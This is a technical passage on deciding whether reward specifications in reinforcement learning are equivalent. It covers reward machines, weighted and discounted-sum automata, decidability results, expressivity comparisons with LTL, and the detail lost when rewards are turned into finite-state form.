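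*FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) uses first-order conditions such as "all yellow checkpoints" or "some blue checkpoint". The first becomes true once the agent has visited every yellow checkpoint since the machine entered its current state, so the machine has to record those visits. If the set of checkpoints is fixed and finite, an ordinary reward machine can do this with a state for each subset of visited yellow checkpoints, and the pair search applies.

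The verdict holds only for that set of objects. A machine that waits for at least one blue checkpoint and one that waits for all of them are equivalent in a maze with one blue checkpoint, but not in a maze with two. Comparing machines for every possible number of objects is harder, and with unrestricted first-order conditions, no algorithm can even decide whether two guards can be true together. The language of Ardon and colleagues is much weaker because each quantifier applies to a single predicate.

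### Nondeterministic automata with weights

So far each trace has had a single run. A weighted automaton has a number, called a weight, on each transition, and it may be nondeterministic, so that one trace can have several runs. There are three common ways to combine a run's weights w₀, w₁, w₂, … into one value:

- Sum: w₀ + w₁ + … + wₙ, for a finite trace.
- Limit average: the average weight per step in the long run, for an infinite trace. If the averages never settle, the definition uses their lower or upper limit.
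- Discounted sum: w₀ + γw₁ + γ²w₂ + …

The value of a trace is the largest value of any of its runs. Some authors use the smallest instead, which makes no real difference because changing the sign of every weight turns one into the other.

Such an automaton can score an agent on whichever of two errands it did better. Each run starts in one of two states and stays there. In one state, every step with coffee has weight 1, and in the other, every step with mail has weight 1. All other steps have weight 0. Each trace has two runs, and its score is the higher of their two scores.

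Two weighted automata are equivalent if they give every trace the same value. The table shows whether an algorithm can decide this when both may be nondeterministic.

| Value of a run | Equivalence |
|---|---|
| Sum | Undecidable |
| Limit average | Undecidable |
| Largest or smallest weight | Decidable (PSPACE-complete) |
| Discounted sum, γ = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | Decidable |
| Discounted sum, any other fixed rational γ | Open as of September 2026 |
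| Discounted sum, different discount factors on different transitions | Undecidable |

*QuAK* (2024), which describes a software toolkit for these automata, summarises most of these results. For limit averages, *Quantitative Language Automata* (2025) reports that no algorithm can decide whether every trace has a value of at least t, but that it is unknown whether one can decide if every trace has a value greater than t.

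#### Why γ = 1/2 is easier than γ = 0.9

*Exact and Approximate Determinization of Discounted-Sum Automata* (Boker and Henzinger, 2014) proves that if 1/γ is a whole number, every discounted-sum automaton that can always continue its run has a deterministic equivalent. The construction records how far each run trails the best one, measured in rewards at the current step, and drops a run once no future rewards could close the gap.

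In the automaton for coffee and mail at γ = 1/2, a weight of 1 at every future step adds up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. If the runs are tied and a step has coffee but no mail, the mail run falls behind by 1 at that step, which is 2 when measured at the next step, so it can at best tie again. The first step with only one of the two events therefore determines which run gives the automaton's value, and a deterministic automaton needs only three states: undecided, coffee and mail.

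At γ = 0.9, future weights can be worth up to 10, so the trailing run may still overtake the other. Each step divides the gap by 0.9, which gives values such as 10/9 and 100/81, with ever larger denominators. Infinitely many different gaps are small enough to close, and a deterministic automaton would need a separate state for each one. So no finite deterministic automaton is equivalent to this one at γ = 0.9.

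The result for whole numbers covers only γ ≤ 1/2. Reinforcement learning usually uses discount factors such as 0.9 or 0.99, which fall in the open case.

#### The open question about discounted sums

Much of the difficulty comes from deciding, given a rational discount factor γ and rational numbers a, b and t, whether some infinite sequence of a's and b's has a discounted sum of exactly t. Boker, Henzinger and Otop (2025) study this problem in detail in *The Target Discounted-Sum Problem*.

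They connect it to automata by building one in which every trace has two runs, with values v and −v. The trace's value is the larger of the two, which is positive unless both are 0. Shifting the weights turns any target t into 0, so every trace has a positive value exactly when no sequence has a discounted sum equal to the target. An algorithm that could decide whether one automaton's values always exceed another's would therefore solve the number problem too.

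The problem is easy for γ ≥ 1/2, because every number between the smallest and largest possible sums is the sum of some sequence. This does not settle the problem for automata at γ = 0.9, since an automaton can restrict which sequences occur. If it allows a choice between a and b only at every seventh step, for example, the effective discount factor is 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.478, which is below 1/2. *The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues, September 2026) still described the general problem as open.

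*On the Comparison of Discounted-Sum Automata with Multiple Discount Factors* (Boker and Hefetz, 2023) solves an important special case. It gives an algorithm that decides whether a nondeterministic automaton is equivalent to a deterministic one for any rational discount factors, even if the two automata use different ones. A checker can therefore compare a nondeterministic specification with an approved reward machine at γ = 0.9, or the returns of an old machine at γ = 0.9 with those of a new machine at γ = 0.99. After enough steps, the remaining rewards in the automaton with stronger discounting are too small to offset even one suboptimal transition in the other, so the algorithm can optimise the two one after the other.

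### How nondeterminism makes comparison undecidable

Boker and Hefetz also prove that comparison is undecidable if different transitions can have different discount factors. Their proof again uses traces that record the commands of a program with counters x and y. In this proof, the value of a trace is the smallest value among its runs.

A deterministic automaton D reads the record. Each command has a whole number λ, and D divides all later weights by λ. For an increase of x, λ is 5, and for a decrease it is 4. The weight of the command itself is (λ − 1)/λ. With this choice, the value of commands with numbers λ₁, …, λₘ is

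1 − 1/(λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₘ).

An increase followed by a decrease gives 4/5 + (3/4)/5 = 0.95, and a decrease followed by an increase gives 3/4 + (4/5)/4 = 0.95. The order of the commands no longer matters, so the value can serve as a counter.

A nondeterministic automaton N reads the same record, and one of its runs swaps the numbers 5 and 4. After two increases and one decrease of x, D has the value 1 − 1/100 = 0.99, while the swapped run has 1 − 1/80 = 0.9875. The swapped run has a lower value than D exactly when there are more increases than decreases, so a lower value means that x ends above zero.

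Other runs of N check for other errors, such as a command out of order or an incorrect test for zero. Some run of N has a lower value than D if the record contains any error, but no run does if the record is correct and shows the program halting with both counters at zero. N therefore has a lower value than D on every trace exactly when the program never halts with both counters at zero, and no algorithm can decide whether that is true. Boker and Hefetz prove that equivalence is also undecidable.

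The proof relies on nondeterminism, because N must check for many possible errors on the same trace, with a separate run for each. It also relies on values that do not depend on the order of events. Ordinary sums have this property without any special weights, and comparing nondeterministic sum automata is undecidable. With one fixed discount factor, an early increase counts for more than a later decrease, so this proof does not apply, and whether comparison is decidable remains open.

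### Why ordinary reward machines are safe

An ordinary reward machine has one run per trace, so it cannot check for many errors in parallel. To compare two such machines, a checker can label each transition of their product with the difference between the two rewards, then check whether any path through this finite graph has a non-zero value. *Nested Weighted Automata* (2015) notes that the standard comparisons are decidable for deterministic weighted automata with all the usual ways of computing values. For discounted sums, the test for equal returns runs in polynomial time.

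Equivalence under limit averages has a similarly simple test. Two reward machines have the same long-run average on every infinite trace exactly when the reward differences around every reachable loop of the product add up to 0. If a loop has a non-zero total, repeating it forever gives different averages. If every loop adds up to 0, the accumulated difference stays bounded, so the average difference per step tends to 0. One-off rewards do not affect this comparison.

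Equivalence is also decidable for functional automata with discounted sums over finite traces. A functional automaton can have several runs on a trace, but they all have the same value, so a checker can use any of them. Boker, Henzinger and Otop report a polynomial-time algorithm for testing whether one functional automaton's value is always at most another's, and running the test in both directions decides equivalence. They also prove that the strict version, "always less than", can be tested with polynomial memory.

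Determinism does not guarantee decidability if a machine can start an unlimited number of helpers. In *Nested Weighted Automata*, a main automaton can start a new helper at each step. Each helper adds up weights, and the main automaton takes the largest total. Even if all the automata are deterministic, the helpers can check a record of a two-counter program's run, which makes some basic questions undecidable. A designer who lets reward machines call other reward machines should therefore limit how many can be active at once.

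### What a checker can do past the limit

#### Searching up to a fixed length

A checker can compare two deterministic machines on all traces of up to H steps, even if they have counters or stacks. Bester and colleagues use a similar limit to keep training finite, since no counter can exceed H times its largest increase per step. Suppose each machine has two states and one counter that changes by at most 1 per step. For H = 100, there are at most (2 × 101)² = 40,804 combinations of states and counter values to search. With two counters per machine, there are about 416 million. The number of possible stacks grows much faster with length. With four possible symbols, there are about 1.5 trillion different stacks of up to 20 symbols.

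Any difference the search finds is real, and the checker can show the trace. If the search finds none, the machines agree on every episode of up to H steps. That is enough for an auditor if training episodes never run longer than that, but anyone who later raises the time limit has to repeat the check.

With discounting, agreement up to step H also limits any later difference. If the two rewards never differ by more than R at any step, the returns on an infinite trace differ by at most

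γᴴ × R/(1 − γ).

For R = 1 and γ = 0.9, if a search of the first 66 steps finds no difference in reward, the returns are within 0.01 of each other. At γ = 0.99, the same guarantee requires 917 steps. The bound also holds for arbitrary reward code, provided that the code always returns a value and the range of rewards is known. For limit averages, agreement on the first H steps gives no such guarantee, because those steps have no effect on the average.

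#### Accepting a small difference

Boker and Henzinger showed in 2014 that, for any δ > 0, every discounted-sum automaton has a deterministic approximation whose values are within δ of the original's. Their method rounds the gaps between runs so that only finitely many distinct gaps remain, and discounting keeps the total rounding error small. The approximation can have exponentially many states. Sum and limit-average automata do not always have such approximations.

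A checker can approximate two nondeterministic automata in this way and compute the largest difference d between the approximations. The largest difference between the originals then lies between d − 2δ and d + 2δ. If d is greater than 2δ, the originals differ. Otherwise, their values differ by at most 4δ, but the checker cannot determine whether they are exactly equal.

If 1/γ is a whole number, a finite automaton can also sort traces by how much two machines' returns differ. Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues (2026), in *Categorizer Automata for Discounted-Sum Payoffs*, build automata that determine which of several intervals contains a discounted sum. When such an automaton reads the reward differences between the two machines, it can separate traces whose returns differ negligibly from those whose returns differ greatly. The number of states grows only linearly with the number of intervals.

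For any rational γ, Bertrand and colleagues compute the exact probability that a run of a finite Markov chain has discounted sum t. A fixed policy with finite memory in a known environment produces such a chain. If the reward at each step is the difference between the rewards of two ordinary reward machines, setting t = 0 gives the probability that a run has the same return under both. If this probability is 1, the returns are equal with probability 1 under this policy, but they might still differ under another.

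#### Tests that sometimes give no answer

A checker can sometimes prove that two machines with several counters are equivalent, even though no method works for every pair. Suppose someone rewrites a counting reward automaton so that every counter goes up and down by 2 instead of 1. The relation "same state, and each counter in the new machine is twice its counterpart in the old one" holds at the start, and every transition preserves it. The same counters are therefore always zero in both machines, so the machines give the same rewards on every trace. The checker can propose simple relations like this one and use a solver to test each against every transition. The machines are equivalent if any relation passes, and the result is "unknown" if none does.

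For sum automata, a checker can try to make both automata deterministic. Almagor, Arbel and Sheinvald (2025), in *Determinization of Min-Plus Weighted Automata is Decidable*, proved that an algorithm can decide whether this is possible. There are three cases:

- If both automata have deterministic equivalents, the checker can compare those exactly.
- If only one does, the automata are different, because equivalent automata would share the same deterministic equivalent.
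- If neither does, this test gives no answer.

In the last case, a coarser comparison may still find a difference. *A Complexity Bound for Determinisation of Min-Plus Weighted Automata* (2026) cites a proof that the "big-O" problem is decidable for automata that take the largest sum. The problem is to determine whether there is a constant k such that one automaton's value is always at most k times the other's, plus k. For automata with non-negative weights, if no such k exists in one direction, the two are different. If one exists in both directions, this shows only that their values grow at similar rates, and one automaton might still assign every trace twice the value that the other does.

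## What a reward loses in a finite-state or logical form

Extra memory makes a specification more expressive but makes equivalence checks slower or impossible. A designer who needs exact checks can instead convert rewards into ordinary reward machines or temporal-logic formulas. The check then compares only the converted versions, so it cannot detect differences lost in the conversion.

### What each format can express

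*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective, including reward machines, LTL and ordinary rewards, which depend only on the current step (s, a, s′). One format is at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. A reward machine ranks policies by expected discounted return, and an LTL formula ranks them by the probability that they satisfy it.

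A reward machine can express everything an ordinary reward can, because an ordinary reward is a reward machine with one state. Three small tasks separate the formats in other ways:

| Task | Ordinary reward | Reward machine | LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a different action in each of two rooms | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rank three fixed behaviours as best, middle and worst | Yes | Yes | No |
| Never break a decoration, with all repeated risks equally bad | No | No | Yes |

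In the first task, the agent starts in either of two rooms with equal probability, and both actions, a and b, take it to the other room. It should use a in one room and b in the other, either way round. No ordinary reward can express this. For a in the first room and b in the second to beat a in both, b must earn more than a in the second room. But for b in the first room and a in the second to beat b in both, a must earn more than b in the second room, which is a contradiction. A reward machine can store the last action and give 1 whenever the next one is different. The LTL formula (a → X b) ∧ (b → X a) also separates the good policies from the bad ones.

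The second task has one state and three actions, and each behaviour repeats one action forever. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 give returns of 10, 0 and −10 at γ = 0.9. Each behaviour produces a single trace, on which an LTL formula is either true or false, so at least two of the three behaviours must tie. In a random environment, LTL can make finer distinctions because the probability of satisfying a formula can lie between 0 and 1.

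For the third task, suppose an agent stands next to a decoration and steps on it with probability α at each time step. If α = 0, the agent satisfies G ¬d with certainty. For any larger α, it eventually breaks the decoration, so its probability of satisfying the formula is 0. Discounted return, by contrast, changes continuously with α. At γ = 0.9, a machine that gives 1 for each safe step values α = 0 at 10, α = 0.001 at about 9.9 and α = 0.5 at about 0.9. Many designers would prefer this gradual scale to a formula that gives α = 0.001 and α = 0.5 the same score.

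None of the three formats can express "at least a 50% chance of success, with no credit for more", because a policy's rating is an average over traces in all three. If success is worth more than failure, raising the probability of success from 50% to 100% always raises that average.

Subramani and colleagues consider only policies that choose actions based on the current environment state alone, but their negative results also hold for policies with memory. Their reward machines and formulas can read every detail of a transition, which in a finite environment amounts to giving each transition its own proposition. A machine that reads only the propositions "coffee" and "office" can express less.

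### Tasks that no ordinary reward can express

Subramani and colleagues adapted the two-room task from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). That paper defines a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of finite runs, and proves that under each definition, some tasks have no ordinary reward that expresses them.

One example is "always move in the same direction" in a gridworld. If the agent can start anywhere, a reward that makes both "always left" and "always up" optimal must make left and up equally good in every square. Mixing the two directions is then also optimal. A reward machine with five states can prevent this by storing the previous move and giving a reward of 1 only when the agent repeats it.

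An algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether an ordinary reward exists for a given task and finite environment. For a set of acceptable policies, it computes how often each policy visits each state, with less weight on later visits. Each policy's return is a linear function of the unknown rewards, so a linear program can search for rewards that give all acceptable policies the same return and give a lower return to every unacceptable policy that differs from one of them in a single action. If no such rewards exist, the task needs a different format. A variant of the problem in which the rewards must come from a finite set of values is NP-hard.

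Abel and colleagues ran this test on random sets of policies in environments with about four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets could not be expressed by any reward, and the expressible share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. More tasks were expressible when acceptable policies only had to be near-optimal and better than all the others. But a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments and still have no single reward that works in all of them.

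*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) summarises a 2023 theorem by Bowling and colleagues that describes more precisely which preferences an ordinary reward can express. If the discount may vary from step to step, these are exactly the preferences that satisfy the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. Roughly, the fifth axiom requires that putting the same step before two continuations only scales the difference in their values.

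The coffee task violates this axiom because scaling cannot turn a tie into a preference. For an agent without coffee, visiting the office is no better than doing nothing. If the agent gets coffee before either continuation, visiting the office becomes better. A reward machine solves the problem by making "has coffee" part of the state.

Skalse and Abate's *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions for when a Markovian reward can express three further classes of task: tasks with several objectives, risk-sensitive tasks and modal tasks. A modal task, such as "always keep a way back to the start", concerns what the agent could do. A trace records only what the agent did, so reward machines and LTL formulas don't capture this requirement either, unless the labelling function marks the states from which the agent can return.

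### Degrees of success

Ardon and colleagues assume that the reward is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, so delivering a half-full cup is as good as delivering a full one. A reward machine can make finer distinctions. In the mining task of Corazza and colleagues, for example, a machine without noise gives 1 for selling gold and 1.1 for selling platinum. With LTLf, an author can attach a reward to each of several formulas, but both approaches allow only a finite number of grades.

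Restricting rewards to 0 and 1 matters more under discounting than under averaging. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2010) prove in *Expressiveness and Closure Properties for Quantitative Languages* that every limit-average automaton with rational weights between 0 and 1 has an equivalent one with only the weights 0 and 1. For instance, alternating rewards of 0 and 1 have the same long-run average as a constant reward of 0.5. For discounted sums, they show that the restriction reduces what automata can express.

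Another way to get a yes-or-no specification is to call a run successful if its return reaches a threshold, which sometimes works. For example, the machine for formula A (coffee, then the office at the same step or later) gives a single reward of 1, so at γ = 0.9 its return is either 0 or a power of 0.9 (1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on). A return of at least 0.85 therefore means that the run finished the task within two steps, which a formula can express.

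The traces that reach a threshold, though, do not always form a language that a finite automaton can recognise. Chatterjee and colleagues show that, for discounted sums, such an automaton exists if no trace has a value close to the threshold. After a fixed number of steps, the remaining rewards are then too small to change the verdict, so the automaton can ignore them. A machine that gives 1 for every coffee does not meet this condition at γ = 0.9 for any threshold from 0 to 10 if coffee can come at any step, because every number in that range is a possible return.

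### Trade-offs between goals

A numerical reward also specifies how much one goal counts against another. Suppose a delivery adds 10 to the reward and each broken decoration subtracts 4, with no discounting. A short route always delivers but breaks one decoration, for a total of 6. A long route breaks nothing but delivers only half the time, so its expected total is 5, and the agent should take the short route.

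Under the formula A ∧ G ¬d, the short route succeeds with probability 0 and the long route with probability 0.5, so the formula favors the long route, whereas the original reward favors the short one. Dropping G ¬d restores the right choice here, but A alone would also accept a route that breaks three decorations, which has a total reward of 10 − 12 = −2. A reward machine that outputs 10 for satisfying A and −4 for each broken decoration preserves the trade-off, provided that it can count repeated breakages as separate events.

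Sometimes a designer wants no exchange rate between two goals. "Minimise the risk of injury, and use speed only to break ties" ranks policies first by risk and then by speed. Subramani and colleagues prove that, in general, no single number per policy can express such a ranking. Each level of risk would need its own interval of values for the different speeds, and these intervals could not overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are more levels of risk than fractions. A large penalty for injuries only approximates the ranking, since a big enough gain in speed can still outweigh a tiny increase in risk.

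### Capped counts

Suppose a reward function gives 1/n for the nth coffee. Representing it exactly would take infinitely many states. A ten-state machine can give the right rewards for the first ten coffees and 1/10 for every coffee after that. A second reward function might match the first for ten coffees and give nothing afterwards. A translator that always repeats the last reward it can represent would turn both into the same ten-state machine, and the check would report that they are equivalent.

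At γ = 0.9, the returns of these two original rewards differ by less than 0.32, because the eleventh coffee cannot come before the eleventh step. If episodes have a time limit of H steps, a machine that counts up to H can represent the reward exactly, but it may be large. Counters avoid the cap, but equivalence becomes undecidable with two or more.

### Measurements sorted into bins

Continuous quantities such as speed cause a similar problem. Suppose a robot delivers coffee at a speed v between 0 and 2 metres per second, and two designers propose different rewards for the delivery:

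- R₁(v) = 0.5v, which favours speed;
- R₂(v) = −v² + 2.5v − 0.75, which favours a moderate speed to avoid spills.

A translator building a reward machine labels speeds below 1 "slow" and the rest "fast". It gives each bin the reward at its midpoint speed, which is 0.5 for "slow" and 1.5 for "fast". Both reward functions give 0.25 at the first midpoint and 0.75 at the second, so both become the same machine.

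| Speed (m/s) | R₁ | R₂ | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1.25 | 0.625 | 0.8125 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The pair search correctly reports that the two machines are output-equivalent. But the original rewards differ by 0.75 at top speed, where R₁ is highest and R₂ is only 0.25.

Narrower bins would reveal this difference. With bins of width 0.1, the midpoint of the top bin is 1.95, where R₁ gives 0.975 and R₂ gives about 0.32. However, for any finite set of bins, some other pair of functions will agree at every midpoint and differ elsewhere. Narrow bins also take a lot of computation when there are several measurements. Three measurements with 20 bins each have 20³ = 8,000 combinations.

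A translator can reduce this problem by reporting the largest error ε in any bin. If two rewards translate to the same machine with errors of at most ε₁ and ε₂, they differ by at most ε₁ + ε₂ at any step. The error is at most 0.25 for R₁ but reaches 1 for R₂ at v = 0, where the function gives −0.75 and the machine gives 0.25. A reviewer who saw that figure would know that they can conclude little about R₂ from the equivalence verdict.

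### Detail that moves into the labelling function

The cut-off of 1 metre per second is in the labelling function, which decides when "fast" holds, and not in the machine. If someone lowers the cut-off to 0.6, a delivery at 0.8 metres per second earns a reward of 0.75 instead of 0.25. The machine is unchanged, and a proof that it matches the approved version is still valid, because the proof takes the labelling function as fixed.

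An author can move any amount of detail into the labels. In the extreme case, a single proposition, *done*, means "the robot has done the job well", and the whole specification is F *done*. Comparing two such specifications is trivial, but a machine this simple can still be hard to audit, because all the difficult questions about the task are now about how the detector for *done* works.

Engineers can sometimes compare two detectors exactly. For the two speed cut-offs, a solver can determine that they disagree if and only if 0.6 ≤ v < 1. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) describes the labelling function as a classifier, and in practice it may be a neural network that reads images. Engineers usually have to rely on tests to compare such networks. If an old and a new detector disagree on 0.1% of steps, the chance of at least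 one disagreement in a 100-step episode can be as high as 10%. This estimate holds only for behaviour like that in the tests.

An equivalence report should therefore specify the exact version of the labelling function used, including thresholds and network weights. If any of these change, engineers need to compare the detectors again, even if the automaton is the same.

### Learning from formulas over infinite traces

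LTL also makes learning harder. An algorithm for ordinary discounted rewards can guarantee that its policy is probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning within ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples the algorithm needs is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula allows such a guarantee in all environments only if it is finitary, meaning that, for some fixed H, the first H steps of any trace determine whether the formula is true.

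The formula F c shows why. Suppose an agent can pull two levers. One opens the way to the coffee with probability p per pull, and the other locks the agent away from it forever with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. The agent doesn't know which lever is which, and until something happens it can only guess. To choose correctly with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs at least

log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

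samples. For δ = 0.1, that is 161 samples at p = 0.01 and about 16,100 at p = 0.0001. Since p is unknown and can be arbitrarily small, no number of samples is enough for every environment.

The proof covers every formula that is not finitary. Each such formula has an infinite trace on which, after any number of steps, a different continuation can still change whether the formula is satisfied. The proof builds the two-lever problem around this trace. Alur and colleagues independently proved a weaker version. In experiments with existing LTL learning algorithms, Yang and colleagues found that the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of learning a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

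A formula is finitary exactly when the only loops in its minimal deterministic automaton are at states where the verdict is already final. F c fails this test because its automaton can loop indefinitely in the state where coffee has not yet arrived. Equivalent formulas always get the same result.

Discounting and time limits recover a guarantee of reliable learning by changing the objective so that the differences that take longest to learn have almost no value. If a machine gives 1 for the first coffee, the best possible return at γ = 0.9 and p = 0.0001 is only about 0.001. With ε = 0.01, either lever is good enough, so the agent need not tell them apart. With a limit of 100 pulls, the best possible chance of getting coffee is about 1%, and again the choice hardly matters.

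Existing PAC algorithms can handle discounted simple reward machines by running on pairs of environment and machine states, although they may need more samples when the machine has more states. LTLf tasks with a fixed maximum episode length have a PAC guarantee, as finitary formulas do, because a learner can treat them as finite-horizon tasks. Writing the length limit in LTL is clumsy because "c holds for 100 steps" needs 100 conjuncts. Yang and colleagues only conjectured that PAC learning is possible for translations of LTL with a fixed parameter, such as the ζ used by Hahn and colleagues.

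A guarantee for the original formula is possible if the agent has more information about the environment, for example that no possible transition has a probability below 0.01. Without such information, only a weaker guarantee is possible, such as the one for the average-reward method in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, which does not bound the time needed to find an optimal policy. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, earlier methods with optimality guarantees need very many samples. That thesis develops a more sample-efficient method, but the general limit still applies to it, as to every method.

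### When the loss is acceptable

Many tasks come in stages, and converting their rewards to finite-state form loses nothing. For example, a reward machine can exactly represent an office task from Krug and Neider in which the agent receives rewards of 1, 2 and 10 as it completes successive errands in the right order. Papers on reward machines often use such examples, but researchers choose tasks that suit the format, so this is weak evidence about how common staged tasks are in practice.

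For other tasks, a designer can pair the finite-state part with a numerical part and check each separately. In the speed example, a machine can track the errand and output a polynomial in v at delivery. Comparing coefficients then shows that R₁ and R₂ differ.

If the total reward is the sum of a machine's output and a separate numerical function, the two parts can also be checked independently. Two rewards are equal if both parts match and are weighted the same way. Equal rewards can still have different parts, because moving 0.1 from one part to the other changes both but leaves the total unchanged. If the parts don't match, the sums therefore still need to be compared.

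The numerical part can itself be an automaton, for example one that tracks energy use. Chatterjee and colleagues show that the sum of two deterministic discounted-sum automata is also a deterministic discounted-sum automaton, so the exact checks for deterministic automata still apply to the total. A deterministic automaton cannot always compute the larger of two values, as in the earlier score for coffee or mail, so designers who want exact checks should combine scores by adding them.

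Code that nobody can check exactly may still be safe if its effect is small. Suppose the training program clips the numerical part of the reward to between −0.01 and 0.01 at each step. At γ = 0.9, the numerical part then adds between −0.1 and 0.1 to the return. If two policies' expected returns from the machine differ by more than 0.2, the numerical part cannot reverse their order, whatever it computes. An auditor then only has to verify the machine and the clipping.

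More expressive formats also require compromises. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive formats in their comparison are intractable to optimise in general. Abel and Ho point out that two representations of the same goal can differ in how easily an agent can plan or learn with them. Specifications also differ in how easily people can audit them. A reviewer can examine the known gaps in a coarse reward machine in advance, but detailed reward code may contain errors that nobody finds.

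The gaps still affect behaviour, because when the coarse reward scores two options equally, the agent will choose between them for other reasons. In the speed example, every speed from 1 to 2 metres per second earns 0.75, but a faster robot arrives sooner and loses less to discounting. It will therefore tend to drive at full speed, which the designer of R₂ wanted to prevent. Adding a cut-off at the speed above which spills become likely would fix this with one more bin. If no small set of bins is good enough, engineers can train on the detailed reward and use the coarse machine as an acceptance test for the trained agent.
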